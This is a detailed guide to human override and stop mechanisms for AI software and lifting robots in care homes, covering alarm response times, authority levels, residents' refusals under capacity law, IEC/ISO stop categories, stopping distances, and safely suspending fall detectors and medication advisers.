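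A device can also give staff more time to respond by calling for help before the harm begins. The University of York's guidance *Considering human-machine interaction* gives the example of an insulin pump that predicts it will lose control of a patient's blood sugar and alerts the nurse to take over. The designer has to decide when the device should hand over control, to whom, with what information and by what means.

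Fifteen seconds to notice an alarm is optimistic. In the observational study *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, nursing assistants took more than five minutes to respond about half the time, partly because there were so many alarms. In the survey *Perspectives of staff nurses*, nurses in four US hospitals said they took about three and a half minutes to respond at night. Even that self-reported time would exceed the two-minute limit.

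The delay is longer if the resident has to raise the alarm. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed videos of 26 real falls by three frail older people. Those who used a call alarm took 70 seconds on average to do so, and staff arrived after another eight minutes, with a range of 2 to 33. The total is more than nine minutes, nearly four times as long as the resident with the trapped arm can wait. None of these studies involved an alarm from a moving machine, which staff might treat as more urgent, but it would be risky to rely on that at night. In *Characteristics and consequences of falls, and preventive interventions in hospitalised patients*, most falls happened on night shifts, when there were fewer nurses per patient.

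The same condition applies to slow harms, on a longer timescale. A nurse who disagrees with the medication adviser has until the next dose to override it. When a fall detector misses a fall, there is no alert for staff to override, so they don't notice the fall until the next check. If rounds are two hours apart, a resident may lie on the floor for two hours, however good the controls are.

### Four levels of authority

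Stopping one turn of one bed is a much smaller decision than taking every bed out of service, and different people should hold the two powers. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a real-time layer for single outputs, a systemic layer for patterns across many cases, and a compliance layer for enforcing rules and contracts. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects one report, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. A care home could divide the powers like this:

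| Decision | Who should hold it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output or stop one movement | Whoever is present, including agency staff | A control within reach |
| Stop use for one resident | Nurse or senior carer on shift; the resident or her representative | Another way to give that resident the same care |
| Suspend use on a ward | Person in charge of the shift, in the building | Extra staff they can call in |
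| Withdraw the system | Registered manager or clinical lead | A replacement service, and a report to the manufacturer |

Overrides that could do more harm if mistaken require more authority. A carer who needlessly stops a bed loses a few minutes, whereas a shift leader who suspends every fall detector removes a safeguard that residents may need. Without the detectors, a carer working alone cannot check 30 residents every hour if each check takes three minutes, because one round takes 90 minutes. The shift leader's power to suspend the detectors is therefore of little use unless she can also call in extra staff.

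Staff must be able to reject a single output or stop a single movement without permission, mainly because there is no time to get it. A two-minute telephone call would raise the total time for the carer who was washing a resident from 105 seconds to 225. The person in the room can also see what the manager on the telephone cannot. Yet Senator Ed Markey, who introduced the US bill, says some nurses cannot override decision software without permission. MeriTalk reports that he has heard this from health workers, but their testimony does not show how common the practice is.

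When staff can override the AI freely, they may also reject good advice. *The Law of Stop* warns of algorithm aversion, the habit of overruling a machine even when it is right. The harm depends on what happens after the override. A stopped bed does less than before, and the worker is standing beside it, but a carer who dismisses a fall alarm from the desk may be leaving someone on the floor. The home can reasonably require her to check the room before dismissing the alarm, which doesn't involve anyone else's approval.

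The power to override is also of little use to a worker who fears punishment for using it. The US bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise a health professional for a proper override, with fines of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. It covers people who hold, or would normally need, a licence, registration or certificate, so an unqualified care assistant could fall outside it.

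Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that from January 2027 California's AB 1979 will require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff exercise independent judgement when AI informs care. The law will also bar facilities from using AI to instruct unlicensed staff in work reserved for licensed staff, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). But the governor vetoed AB 2575, which would have banned retaliation against workers for overriding AI or for relying on it. He objected that the bill's standard of proof was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes.

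The vetoed bill would also have stopped AI developers and facilities from avoiding liability by arguing that a worker had failed to override the tool. Without such a rule, a carer can be blamed for failing to stop the tool when she had no realistic chance of doing so. A home can put both protections in its own policy, and it should extend them to care assistants, who are the most likely to be in the room.

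### The resident's own stop and refusal

A resident who presses the stop button, cries out or pushes at the sling is telling staff to stop now. If she says she does not want the machine used on her again, she is refusing it. Only a refusal raises the question of mental capacity, meaning her ability to make that particular decision. Staff should halt first whatever her diagnosis, provided that halting leaves her safe. If she is in mid-air, they should lower her by the shortest safe route, even if the motors have to run for a few more seconds.

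In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions. She has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. An unwise choice doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. Capacity also varies with the decision, so a resident may have capacity to refuse a bedroom sensor but not to decide on a change in her heart medicine.

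If she cannot decide even with help, an attorney or court-appointed deputy with power over her health and welfare may decide for her. Otherwise staff must act in her best interests. They should consult her son, but he cannot consent for her just because he is her son. A relative can still end up controlling the technology in practice. One participant told Meng and colleagues that his or her son had set up the system and checked what could be turned on. Another participant with mild impairment objected to a system that kept sending him to his family, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A home should ask for the legal document before it gives a relative the controls, and should never make a resident wait for a relative's approval to stop the system.

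People may not use an alarm even when it is within reach. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* followed people over 90, including care home residents who all had call bells in their rooms. In 62 of 66 falls in institutional care where the person was alone and could not get up, nobody used the alarm. A bell beside the bed is little use to someone on the floor across the room, but people in sheltered housing, most of whom had a personal alarm, usually a pendant, also did not use an alarm in 23 of 39 such falls. A better-placed button would probably help some residents, but many others would still depend on someone noticing. For them, the requirement should list signs of distress as triggers, chosen by people who know how each resident shows pain or fear.

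A home should also set dates for reviewing each resident's arrangement, because residents who don't complain don't necessarily agree with it. One man with moderate impairment told Meng and colleagues that limits that would once have angered him now suited him, and staff cannot always tell such contentment from resignation.

Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* that patients need accessible ways to request human review, refuse certain kinds of AI action and withdraw permission altogether. These must not depend solely on the system the patient is challenging. A resident who objects to a talking robot should not have to ask the robot to switch itself off. Liu and Liu add that a facility must not treat the lack of an immediate replacement as continued consent. A home that has cut its night checks should therefore not assume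 that a resident still consents to a bedroom sensor because no replacement is ready.

A resident's refusal can still conflict with her safety. If a resident with capacity refuses a fall detector despite three recent falls, the home should explain the risk, offer checks or a pendant, record her decision and switch the detector off. Leaving it on for her own good would override her decision. If a resident without capacity fights the turning bed every night, her resistance is evidence about her best interests, and staff should try turning her by hand, at other times or with someone she trusts. The 2005 Act allows restraint only if staff reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to that harm. Running the bed while she resists would have to meet the same test, and it seldom will if two people could turn her gently.

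### Two proposals for acting before a person can

When a person cannot intervene in time, something else has to act first. *The Law of Stop* notes that it is sometimes safest for a machine to stop itself and then call someone. Two proposals from 2026 apply this idea to software, but both are conceptual and nobody has yet tested either on patients.

Cohen and colleagues are concerned with hospital triage software that marks older patients down for their age. Their Autonomous High-Load Safety Mode operates when a case is acute or when the hospital passes a set level of strain, such as a long triage queue or too few clinicians per patient. The software uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, and computes:

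*R = |φ<sub>age</sub>| / Σ|φ<sub>i</sub>|*

*R* is the size of age's contribution (φ) divided by the sum of the sizes of all the contributions. Suppose age contributes −0.30, low oxygen −0.05, good kidney function +0.10 and an independent life at home +0.15. The sizes add up to 0.60, so *R* is 0.5. If the hospital has set its limit at 0.4, a fixed rule withholds the recommendation and offers a cautious substitute based on physiological measurements. The rule cannot start irreversible treatment or deny care. The attending clinician confirms or overrides the substitute, and a committee later reviews the logged case.

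In their thought experiment, the software gives a 79-year-old with acute respiratory distress low priority for intensive care. The rule suppresses that advice, the doctor admits the patient, and the patient recovers. Because the recovery is invented, it is not evidence of how often the rule would be right.

The proposal specifies a trigger, a person, an action and a record, but it sets no time limit for the clinician and does not define exactly what makes the substitute "conservative". If one bed is left, caution for one patient may mean delay for another. The rule takes effect quickly, but the final decision still falls to a clinician who is overloaded by definition. Cohen and colleagues list overreliance by tired clinicians among the risks, along with the suppression of valid advice. Age can also affect the model's output through other inputs. If the model relies on the number of medicines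 a patient takes, *R* may stay low while the older patient still loses the bed.

The mode would fit a care home poorly. A limit on residents per carer that suits daytime staffing could keep the mode on every night, and the clinician with final authority would be off site, reachable by telephone.

Liu and Liu discuss AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks such as booking tests, sending messages and updating records. They define recoverability as the ability to notice that care has gone wrong, interrupt the agent, work out what has happened and redirect care while that is still possible. The remaining opportunity to redirect care depends on the patient's physical condition, whether staff and tests are available in time, and how reliable the information is. An agent can use up that opportunity without making any obvious mistake.

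Their example is a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. The patient is travelling, so the agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may have removed the only reminder to reschedule the test.

Under the proposal, a separate supervisory service keeps a ledger with a deadline and a responsible person for every outstanding obligation. If the test is still unconfirmed when the time left before the deadline falls within a set buffer, the service suspends the agent's permission to postpone tests or change doses. The agent may still contact the patient and make recommendations, and the patient keeps taking the medicine. A clinician has taken over only after working out what happened and accepting responsibility, not after just acknowledging an alert.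 If nobody accepts responsibility in time, the service alerts a backup. The agent regains its suspended permissions only when a person renews them for a stated purpose and period.

The time condition applies here in days instead of seconds. Suppose the test is due by noon on Monday, and arranging it, getting the result and reviewing it take two working days. The agent then has to lose its powers at noon on Thursday rather than noon on Saturday, because the clinic may be closed at the weekend.

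The proposal covers all seven parts of a requirement but leaves the hospital to set the deadlines and limits, none of which has been clinically validated yet. It also assumes that a clinician is available to take over. Liu and Liu concede that there may be none when several institutions share a patient's care, as is usual for a care home resident with a family doctor, a hospital clinic and an outside pharmacy. Too many suspensions could also lead staff to renew permissions without checking them.

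They expect little benefit for software that already waits for a clinician's approval. That covers most current products, at least for treating high blood pressure, where the US health-technology assessor PHTI found that most tools on the market only display data or make recommendations.

Liu and Liu say their framework would need rethinking if low recoverability does not predict failed takeovers better than ordinary measures of how ill the patient is, or if suspending agents does not reduce these failures or overloads staff. In the meantime, a home can try the ledger on paper by giving every postponed test a deadline and a named owner, and keeping the task open until someone has reviewed the right resident's result.

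## Choosing and specifying a hardware stop

A device with motors needs a stop that acts on the motors regardless of what the software is doing. Machines can respond to the same red button in different ways, and some of those responses are dangerous to a person hanging in a sling. A care home buying a transfer robot has to specify what the robot does when someone presses the button, as well as where the button goes.

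### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, summarise them as part of a proposal for supervising robots after sale:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts, drops or stops on its brakes.
- Category 1 slows the machine to a halt under control and then cuts the power.
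- Category 2 slows the machine to a halt under control and keeps the power on, so that the motors can hold their position.

Cutting the power is often the right way to stop a factory machine, because a saw is harmless once it stops turning. In a lifting device, however, the motors may be all that is holding the resident up. Without other support, the arm sags or drops when the power is cut. If brakes grip suddenly, the resident stays in the air but may swing into the bed rail. A gripper can keep squeezing without power, and a two-legged robot may fall over because it needs its motors to balance.

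Under IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop works only while the motors and their controller are working, and somebody may have pressed the button because one of them has a fault. Category 2 is suitable for a protective stop, such as pausing the robot when a visitor walks in front of it.

For a lift, the better solution is mechanical brakes that springs clamp shut whenever the power is off. Some hoists get a similar effect from a screw drive that a person's weight cannot turn backwards. With either, the resident stays where she is after a category 1 stop or if the battery goes flat. A home should ask in writing for one of these mechanisms, and for the heaviest weight it can hold, because without one neither permitted stop category is safe while the lift is holding her.

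### What the general standards require

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machines, requires a stop that works at all times, can be triggered by a single action and overrides every other function. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the control by hand, and the reset alone must not restart it. The stop must not create new hazards or hinder the release of a trapped person. Eide and Holt also quote its rule that an emergency stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". A manufacturer therefore cannot leave out a collision sensor and rely on a carer to press the button.

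IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires an emergency stop only where the manufacturer needs one to make the risk acceptable (clause 9.2.4). The control must be within easy reach, stop the movement in a single action and cause no further hazard. The manufacturer must also be able to rely on the operator to be close enough and react quickly enough. A worker beside a powered lift can meet that last condition, but a night carer 36 metres from a turning bed probably cannot, so the bed's manufacturer would need some other protection.

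The explanatory annex to the third edition of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005) distinguishes an emergency stop, which halts movement, from an "emergency off" device, which disconnects all power. The standard has no general requirement for an emergency off device. An off switch has to meet the rules for emergency stops only if the manufacturer also intends it to serve as one, so a buyer who sees a large red switch should ask whether it is an emergency stop.

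Clause 9.2.5 covers releasing the patient. According to the annex, a power failure can cause unwanted movements, and someone may then need to take pressure off the patient or move them out of a hazardous position. A care home needs to know whether one worker can do this with the power off and without tools.

### When the way down fails too

The 2006 edition of ISO 10535, the standard for hoists that transfer people, required every hoist to have an emergency lowering device. ISO's *Assistive products* (2021), which replaced it, covers mobile and ceiling hoists, hoists that raise a person to standing, and the slings or seats that hold the person being lifted, but not devices that carry people between floors.

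*Risks to Service users known to self-hoist and transfer*, a 2010 alert from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the death of a person who lived alone and was using a ceiling hoist without help. The hoist failed during a transfer, the emergency lowering device also failed, and the person had no means of calling anyone. The manufacturer had intended that model for use with a carer present, who could have summoned help.

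The alert gives no cause for either failure. A backup protects people much less if one fault can disable both it and the main system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hoist fails once in 10,000 transfers and its lowering device fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in a million transfers. If one hoist failure in ten also disables the lowering device, because the two share a battery or a jammed strap, both fail about once in 92,000 transfers, roughly eleven times as often. A buyer should ask which parts the two systems share. The home also needs a third way down that does not depend on the machine, such as a second hoist and enough people to use it.

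HSE told providers to work out what would happen if any part of the equipment failed while someone was hoisting without a carer. If that person would need help, they must have a way to call for it that they can reach in the emergency. The 2006 standard required a communication device for stationary hoists only where the user lived alone. That wording would not have covered a care home resident who hoists herself while staff are busy elsewhere. HSE's alert does mention care homes, including places where a resident is likely to try hoisting herself with no carer present.

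Even when a worker is present, she may be unable to fetch help because she is afraid to let go of the resident. She needs an alarm that works when the hoist has lost power, either on her clothing or on the hoist's hand control.

### A standard for care robots that leaves out carrying people

The current standard for robots in personal care is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people, but not robots that are medical devices. According to the standard, no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed when it was published.

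A revision is close to completion. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, according to the draft's listing, ISO's *Robotics*. The catalogue entry for the revision, also titled *Robotics*, still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. Buyers should check the catalogue before they name an edition in a contract.

The 2024 consultation draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has clauses on stopping functions, braking, restarting, wireless controls and moving a robot in an emergency. It treats ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 as indispensable, so their rules on emergency stops would also apply. But it drops the clauses on robots that carry people, contains no requirements for transporting anyone, and still excludes medical devices. A working draft of a separate ISO standard, also titled *Robotics*, covers safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. It too excludes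 medical devices and the transport or lifting of people.

Once the revision replaces the 2014 edition, these exclusions may leave some care robots covered only by the general machinery standards. IEC 60601-1 covers a robot sold as a medical device, and ISO 10535 covers a machine built like a hoist, but neither may apply to a robot that carries residents in its arms and that its manufacturer sells to protect workers' backs.

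A certificate could also mislead the buyer. The draft applies to a robot with several uses if any of them falls within its scope. A machine that delivers meals and lifts residents might therefore have a genuine certificate that covers only meal delivery. The home should ask which standard and edition the manufacturer tested the stop against, and whether the test included a person's weight.

### Safe states during one transfer

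The right response to a stop depends on the stage of the transfer. The example in the table is a wheeled robot that lifts a resident from her bed and lowers her into a wheelchair, with one worker beside it. The robot's brakes hold without power. The entries are illustrative, and the real ones should come from the manufacturer's risk analysis.

| Stage | Safe state | Right stop | Next human action |
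|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: the robot drives up to the bed | Robot still and clear of the resident | Category 0 or 1, whichever halts it in the shorter distance | Release the wheel brakes, push the robot away and fetch the manual hoist |
| Grip: its arms close around her | Nothing pressing on her, and her weight still on the bed | Category 1, with the arms opening slightly before the power goes | Check for trapped skin, fingers and tubes, then free her by hand |
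| Lift: she leaves the mattress | Lying on the bed again | Category 1, with the brakes holding her | Leave the bed where it is and lower her with the emergency device |
| Carry: she is over open floor | Held still, then resting on a bed or chair | Category 1, with gentle braking | Steady her, call a second worker, bring a bed or chair under her and lower her |
| Lower: she comes down into the wheelchair | Fully seated, with the robot bearing none of her weight | Category 1, with the brakes holding her | Look underneath; lower her if nothing is trapped, or raise her by hand if something is |

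Category 1 appears in every row, so a contract that specifies only the category omits most of the important details. At the grip stage, for example, the robot has to loosen its arms before it loses power.

The last row shows a weakness in emergency lowering devices, which can only move the person down. If her foot is caught between the footrest and the robot's arm, lowering her will crush it. The home therefore also needs a way to raise her without power, or a second hoist close enough to take her weight.

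A two-legged robot has no safe state in the carry row unless it can stay upright without power, perhaps by first sinking onto a wide, stable base.

Eide and Holt propose a gentler sequence for problems that a robot's monitoring software detects. They treat withdrawing a robot's permission to act and stopping its motors as separate decisions, using the transfer of a patient from bed to wheelchair to show why. The robot first enters a restricted mode and slows down. It then brings the current action to a safe intermediate point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop. A collision, excessive force or a sudden move outside the robot's permitted area may call for a category 0 stop at any stage.

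Letting the robot finish its movement before it stops makes sense when its movements are still reliable, as they might be during a gradual decline in performance. It is the wrong response to a carer pressing the stop button, because she may be trying to prevent that very movement. At night there may also be no qualified person to take over, and a category 0 stop in mid-transfer is safe only if the brakes hold.

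Eide and Holt have not tested the sequence or set time limits for its steps. They also do not say whether the mechanism for withdrawing permission must meet the reliability grades that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 set for safety controls. Until a manufacturer can answer that, a home should treat the sequence as an addition to the emergency stop.

### How far the robot travels after the press

A mobile robot keeps moving for a moment after someone presses the button, first because the signal takes time to reach the brakes and then because the brakes take time to work. The distance is:

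*d = vt + v² / 2a*

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the delay before braking starts and *a* is the rate of braking. At 0.8 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.6 m/s², the robot covers 0.16 metres before the brakes act and 0.20 metres while they slow it. It stops after 0.36 metres. A longer delay increases only the first part:

| Delay (seconds) | Distance before braking (metres) | Distance while braking (metres) | Total (metres) |
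|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

A delay of one second nearly triples the stopping distance, even with the same brakes. To stop within the original 0.36 metres with that delay, the robot would have to slow to about 0.33 metres a second. The carer's reaction time also adds distance. If she takes 1.5 seconds to see the danger and press the button, the robot travels another 1.2 metres at its original speed.

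Cutting the power at once can make the robot travel further before it stops. If a category 0 stop leaves the wheels free to roll, and friction slows the robot at only 0.3 m/s², it travels 1.23 metres after someone presses the button instead of 0.36. If a brochure calls a stop "immediate", the word may refer only to the power cut.

A resident may also be walking towards the robot. In the table's first row the robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop, and a resident moving at half a metre a second covers 0.35 metres in that time. The resident and the robot must therefore be at least 0.71 metres apart when someone presses the button. Designers often take people's approach speeds from another standard, ISO 13855. According to a footnote in ISO's 2024 draft, they should consider whether those speeds suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. Many residents walk more slowly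 than a factory worker, but they are also less able to step aside, and one who stumbles forwards may reach the robot sooner than her walking speed suggests.

A lower speed limit for a robot carrying someone in a sling reduces both its stopping distance and how far the person swings when it stops. If the robot stops dead, the person swings forward by roughly *v*√(*L*/*g*), where *v* is the robot's speed, *L* is the strap length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a one-metre strap, the swing would be about 26 centimetres at 0.8 metres a second, but only about 6 centimetres at 0.2 metres a second.

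The 2024 draft includes an example of how to evaluate braking distance. The home should ask the manufacturer for distances measured on a floor similar to its own, with the robot empty and with its heaviest permitted load. It should also ask for both the average and the longest delay in the tests.

### Reach, and controls that stop on release

If a resident's arm catches on the bed rail, the worker will probably have one hand on the resident and must be able to reach the stop with the other. A single button on the back of the robot may be out of reach. A button on each side and another on the hand control would cover most of the places where the worker might stand. ISO 13850 advises mounting hand-operated stops between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, which suits a standing worker but not someone the robot has knocked down.

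A carer may also have to catch up with a moving robot to stop it. If the carer walks at 1.2 metres a second and starts two metres behind a robot moving at 0.8 metres a second, catching it takes five seconds, in which time the robot travels four metres. This is a good argument for a portable stop or wall-mounted buttons for robots that travel along corridors.

Another solution is a control that allows movement only while the worker presses it and stops the machine when she lets go. The annex to IEC's standard recommends this kind of control where the operator guides the movement, provided that she can see the result and the speed is low enough. The worker doesn't lose time finding a button, and the machine stops if she slips or faints and releases the control. But the control occupies one of her hands and keeps her beside the robot, so the home saves less labour. A frightened worker may also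 grip harder instead of letting go, so some industrial robots have a three-position switch that stops the machine if she either releases it or squeezes it fully.

The annex also mentions controls that need both hands, which keep the operator's fingers out of the machinery. They would be a poor choice for most transfers because the worker would have no hand free to steady the resident.

There is little evidence on how quickly people use such controls. The call-bell studies timed a different task, and Eide and Holt are still asking people in healthcare for timings. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concerned physical safety. Recent work emphasised collision avoidance, joints that yield on contact, and ways to cope with faults and falls. Such features may reduce the need for a stop, but each home still has to find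 out whether its own night staff can reach the button in time.

### Wired or wireless

An advantage of a wired stop is that a broken cable can halt the machine, because the motors have power only while current flows through the circuit. However, cables tangle in bed frames and limit where the carer can stand. She can carry a wireless stop with her, but it may run out of battery, be out of range or belong to a different robot. None of these faults is obvious from looking at the button, and a carer who presses the wrong handset may halt another robot while hers keeps moving.

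The usual protection is for the robot to stop if it loses the handset's signal. The manufacturer has to decide how long the signal can be missing before the robot stops. If the robot waits half a second on top of the original 0.2 seconds, its stopping distance at 0.8 metres a second rises from 0.36 to 0.76 metres. A shorter wait reduces the distance but causes more unnecessary stops, some of them while the robot is holding a resident in the air.

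Every machine that lifts or carries people should have a fixed, wired stop button, with a wireless one only as an extra. Each wireless handset should show which robot it controls and whether the link is working. If the link fails during a lift, the brakes should hold the resident, and the worker should be able to lower her without first restoring the signal.

### Independence from the AI and the network

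At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, a humanoid robot lost its remote connection during a live demonstration, fell on its back and kept moving. A columnist in Mint reports that staff had to pin it down to switch it off. The account is brief and gives no technical cause. A care worker alone at night could hardly pin down a machine that weighs as much as she does.

The columnist wants a hardware emergency stop that cuts the power to movement and does not depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot following commands. The columnist is right to want this independence, because a button that only sends the AI a request to stop fails if the AI has frozen, and a spoken command also depends on the robot recognising a voice in a noisy room. The button should act directly on the motor circuit, through parts that work when the AI computer is off. If the robot is holding a resident, cutting the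 power protects her only if brakes keep the arms in place, though this matters less for the household robots the columnist has in mind.

Independence also improves security. Eide and Holt warn that false signals in a robot's monitoring system could hide a real fault or force a dangerous stop. An attacker who can send a stop command over the network could leave a resident suspended mid-lift. A remote command during a lift should trigger a controlled halt with the brakes holding, and nobody should be able to release the brakes or restart the robot from outside the room.

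### Resetting the machine

After an emergency stop on a lift, the worker has to lower the resident, and later somebody has to decide whether the lift is fit to use again. These tasks need different permissions. If both require the manager's key or an engineer's password, the resident can be stuck in the air until someone unlocks the reset. Anyone trained to use the lift should be able to lower the resident by hand without resetting it, but only the people named in the home's procedure should return it to use.

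After the reset, a robot that plans its own movements should discard its old plan, check the scene again and wait for a separate command to start. During the stop, the resident may have slid down in the sling, and the worker may have moved the wheelchair. If the robot resumes its old plan, it could lower the resident onto the floor.

### Accidental presses and confused residents

A worker can lean on an emergency stop by mistake, or a resident can hit it with her elbow. The annex to IEC's standard suggests recessed controls and a separate "enable" step against accidental operation, but these are meant to prevent unintended movements, and both would slow down an emergency stop. A low collar around the button can prevent some accidental presses without hiding it, but a locked cover or a confirmation screen would defeat the button's purpose. It is better to make a mistaken press harmless, so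 that the resident stays securely held and the worker can continue within a minute.

Residents with dementia may press the stop button because it is red, because they are frightened or because something hurts. The button should stay within a resident's reach wherever a halt leaves her safe, even though moving it would prevent these interruptions, because she may be the first to feel that the machine is trapping her. If halts in mid-air frighten her or put her at risk, the home should question whether the machine suits her. Repeated presses may mean that she is in pain or does not want the machine, and a worker who gets used to resetting the machine without looking at her will miss that.

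Only authorised users should be able to operate the controls that start movement. Otherwise, a confused resident could press the "up" button and begin hoisting herself with nobody there, as in the situation HSE described. The IEC annex lists key switches, fingerprint switches and password cards as ways to prevent unauthorised movement. A fingerprint switch is unlikely to work for a carer in gloves, and an agency worker may not have the card. The lock should block the start of a new lift but leave the emergency stop and the emergency lowering device free for anyone to use.

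## Suspending software that has no stop button

Halting a lift ends the danger from its motors, but switching off a fall detector creates a danger, because a resident may fall and nobody will come. Suspending a deterioration score, a number that software calculates from readings such as pulse and breathing rate to show which patients may be getting worse, is also risky. If nurses don't go back to judging the readings themselves, a patient can decline without anyone noticing. A medication adviser can cause harm by giving wrong advice while it is running, or by being switched off after staff have stopped looking for the problems it used to flag.

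This changes the order of events. A worker stops a lift first and arranges the rest of the care afterwards, but a home with a faulty fall detector should usually start its checks before switching the detector off. Suppose the detector misses three falls in ten. It still catches seven, and the home loses those too if it acts too soon. In the meantime, staff need to know that a quiet detector doesn't mean a safe resident. Rotherham Council's *Assistive technology and telecare* applies the same order to equipment that a person no longer needs, which staff should withdraw only when any alternative provision is in place. (Telecare means alarms and sensors that call for help from a distance.)

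The exception is output that is dangerous in itself. If the medication adviser starts recommending double doses, staff should hide its suggestions at once, because it is safer to go without advice overnight than to risk following wrong advice.

### Finding the output, then hiding or halting it

One system can send its output to many places. Under NHS England's telecare specification, *Telecare v1.0.0*, an alert can go to a relative, a neighbour, a call centre or the emergency services. If a care home removes a detector from the staff app, a resident's daughter may therefore keep getting its alerts, or stop getting them without knowing. Staff may also keep using old output, such as a score on a printed handover sheet or a frozen on-screen reading that still looks current.

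Devices may also share equipment. The UK National Fire Chiefs Council's *Technology Enabled Care Policy Position Statement* describes alarms with both fall sensors and linked smoke detection. Someone who unplugs the hub to stop false fall alerts might disconnect the smoke detector too. The home should list every output and shared part when it installs the system, because staff won't have time to trace them when a fault occurs at night.

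The next decision is whether to hide the output or halt the software. If the output is hidden, the software keeps running, but staff no longer see or receive what it produces. This suits a deterioration score that doctors suspect is wrong, because they can later compare the hidden scores with what happened to the patients. Hiding works only if it covers every output, including any pages the score sends to the emergency team as well as the number in the chart.

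Halting the software stops it from processing any data. A home needs to do this when a resident withdraws her consent to a bedroom microphone, because hiding the alerts would leave the microphone recording her. Halting can make the restart harder, though, because a system like the one in Dorset may need another two weeks to rebuild its profile of each resident. A buyer should ask how long the old profile remains usable after a break.

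Once the software is suspended, everyone who relies on it needs to know that it is off, why, and what replaces it. That includes residents, relatives, agency workers arriving for the next shift and any outside call centre. Centre for Care's *On hold* (2025) describes how a telecare operator tries to speak to the person through a unit in the home, then closes the call or summons help, often from a relative or neighbour. Any of these people could assume that another is still watching.

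The list of people to tell also has to be right. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that staff at the phone company BT could make mistakes when checking whether customers had telecare before moving their lines, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT*. A care home has far fewer people to keep track of, but a notice on the detector's receiver would still help the agency worker who missed the handover.

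### The staff time that a suspension takes

Take a 40-bed home with 16 residents at high risk of falling. While the detector is off, staff visit each of the 16 every hour, and a visit takes three minutes including the walk:

*16 residents × 3 minutes = 48 minutes of staff time an hour*

These figures are invented, and a home can substitute its own. After the checks, a carer working alone would have 12 minutes an hour for everything else, so helping one resident in the toilet for 15 minutes would put her behind. With two carers, the checks would take 40% of their combined time. Over a ten-hour night, they would take eight hours of staff time, which is most of an extra shift.

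The net extra work is a little less, because staff no longer have to answer the detector's alarms. If it normally raises four an hour and each takes three minutes, the suspension saves 12 minutes an hour, which leaves 36 minutes of extra work.

If nobody else can come in, the shift leader has to choose whom to check less often:

| Plan for the 16 residents | Staff minutes an hour | Longest time on the floor before a check |
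|---|---|---|
| Everyone hourly | 48 | 1 hour |
| Four at highest risk every half hour, the other 12 every two hours | 42 | 30 minutes for the four, 2 hours for the rest |
| Four at highest risk hourly, the other 12 every two hours | 30 | 1 hour for the four, 2 hours for the rest |
| Everyone every two hours | 24 | 2 hours |

A lone carer with only 20 spare minutes an hour cannot carry out even the last plan. She can make six visits an hour, so a full round takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. A home in that position should write down the interval it can achieve and call for help, instead of recording hourly checks that nobody made. The checks may also disturb residents' sleep, as the Dorset pilot suggested.

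Some services have nobody who could take over if their software is suspended. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. Its main selling point is that it works without a trained reader on site, so a clinic that suspends it may have no one to read the X-rays. A care home moves towards the same position if it cuts its night staff after buying detectors.

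### Recording the gap and restarting

Protection rarely ends at the moment someone presses "suspend". Suppose a detector fails at 01:40 and staff notice at 02:25. One carer starts a round immediately and finishes it at 03:13, so the last resident has had no protection for 93 minutes. A log that starts at 02:25 shows only 48 of those minutes. If a self-test had alerted the carer at 01:45, she could have finished the round by 02:33, reducing the longest gap to 53 minutes.

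The override log should give the last time the system was known to work, the time staff found out and the time they completed the first round. It should also name the residents affected, the person who suspended the system, the reason, and any checks that staff missed. If nobody knows when the detector failed, the gap in monitoring runs from the last alarm or test that someone can confirm.

Before the software returns to normal use, staff have to look for what it missed. After a fall detector has been off, they should check each affected resident for bruises, pain or a change in how she moves, since a resident with dementia may have fallen, got up and forgotten it. For a deterioration score, nurses should take fresh readings and enter the ones they wrote on paper with their original times. Otherwise a pulse from three in the morning may be scored as if it were new.

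After a home suspends a medication adviser, a pharmacist or doctor should review every prescription that changed while the software was off. If the home suspended it for giving bad advice, the review also has to cover suggestions that staff accepted before the suspension.

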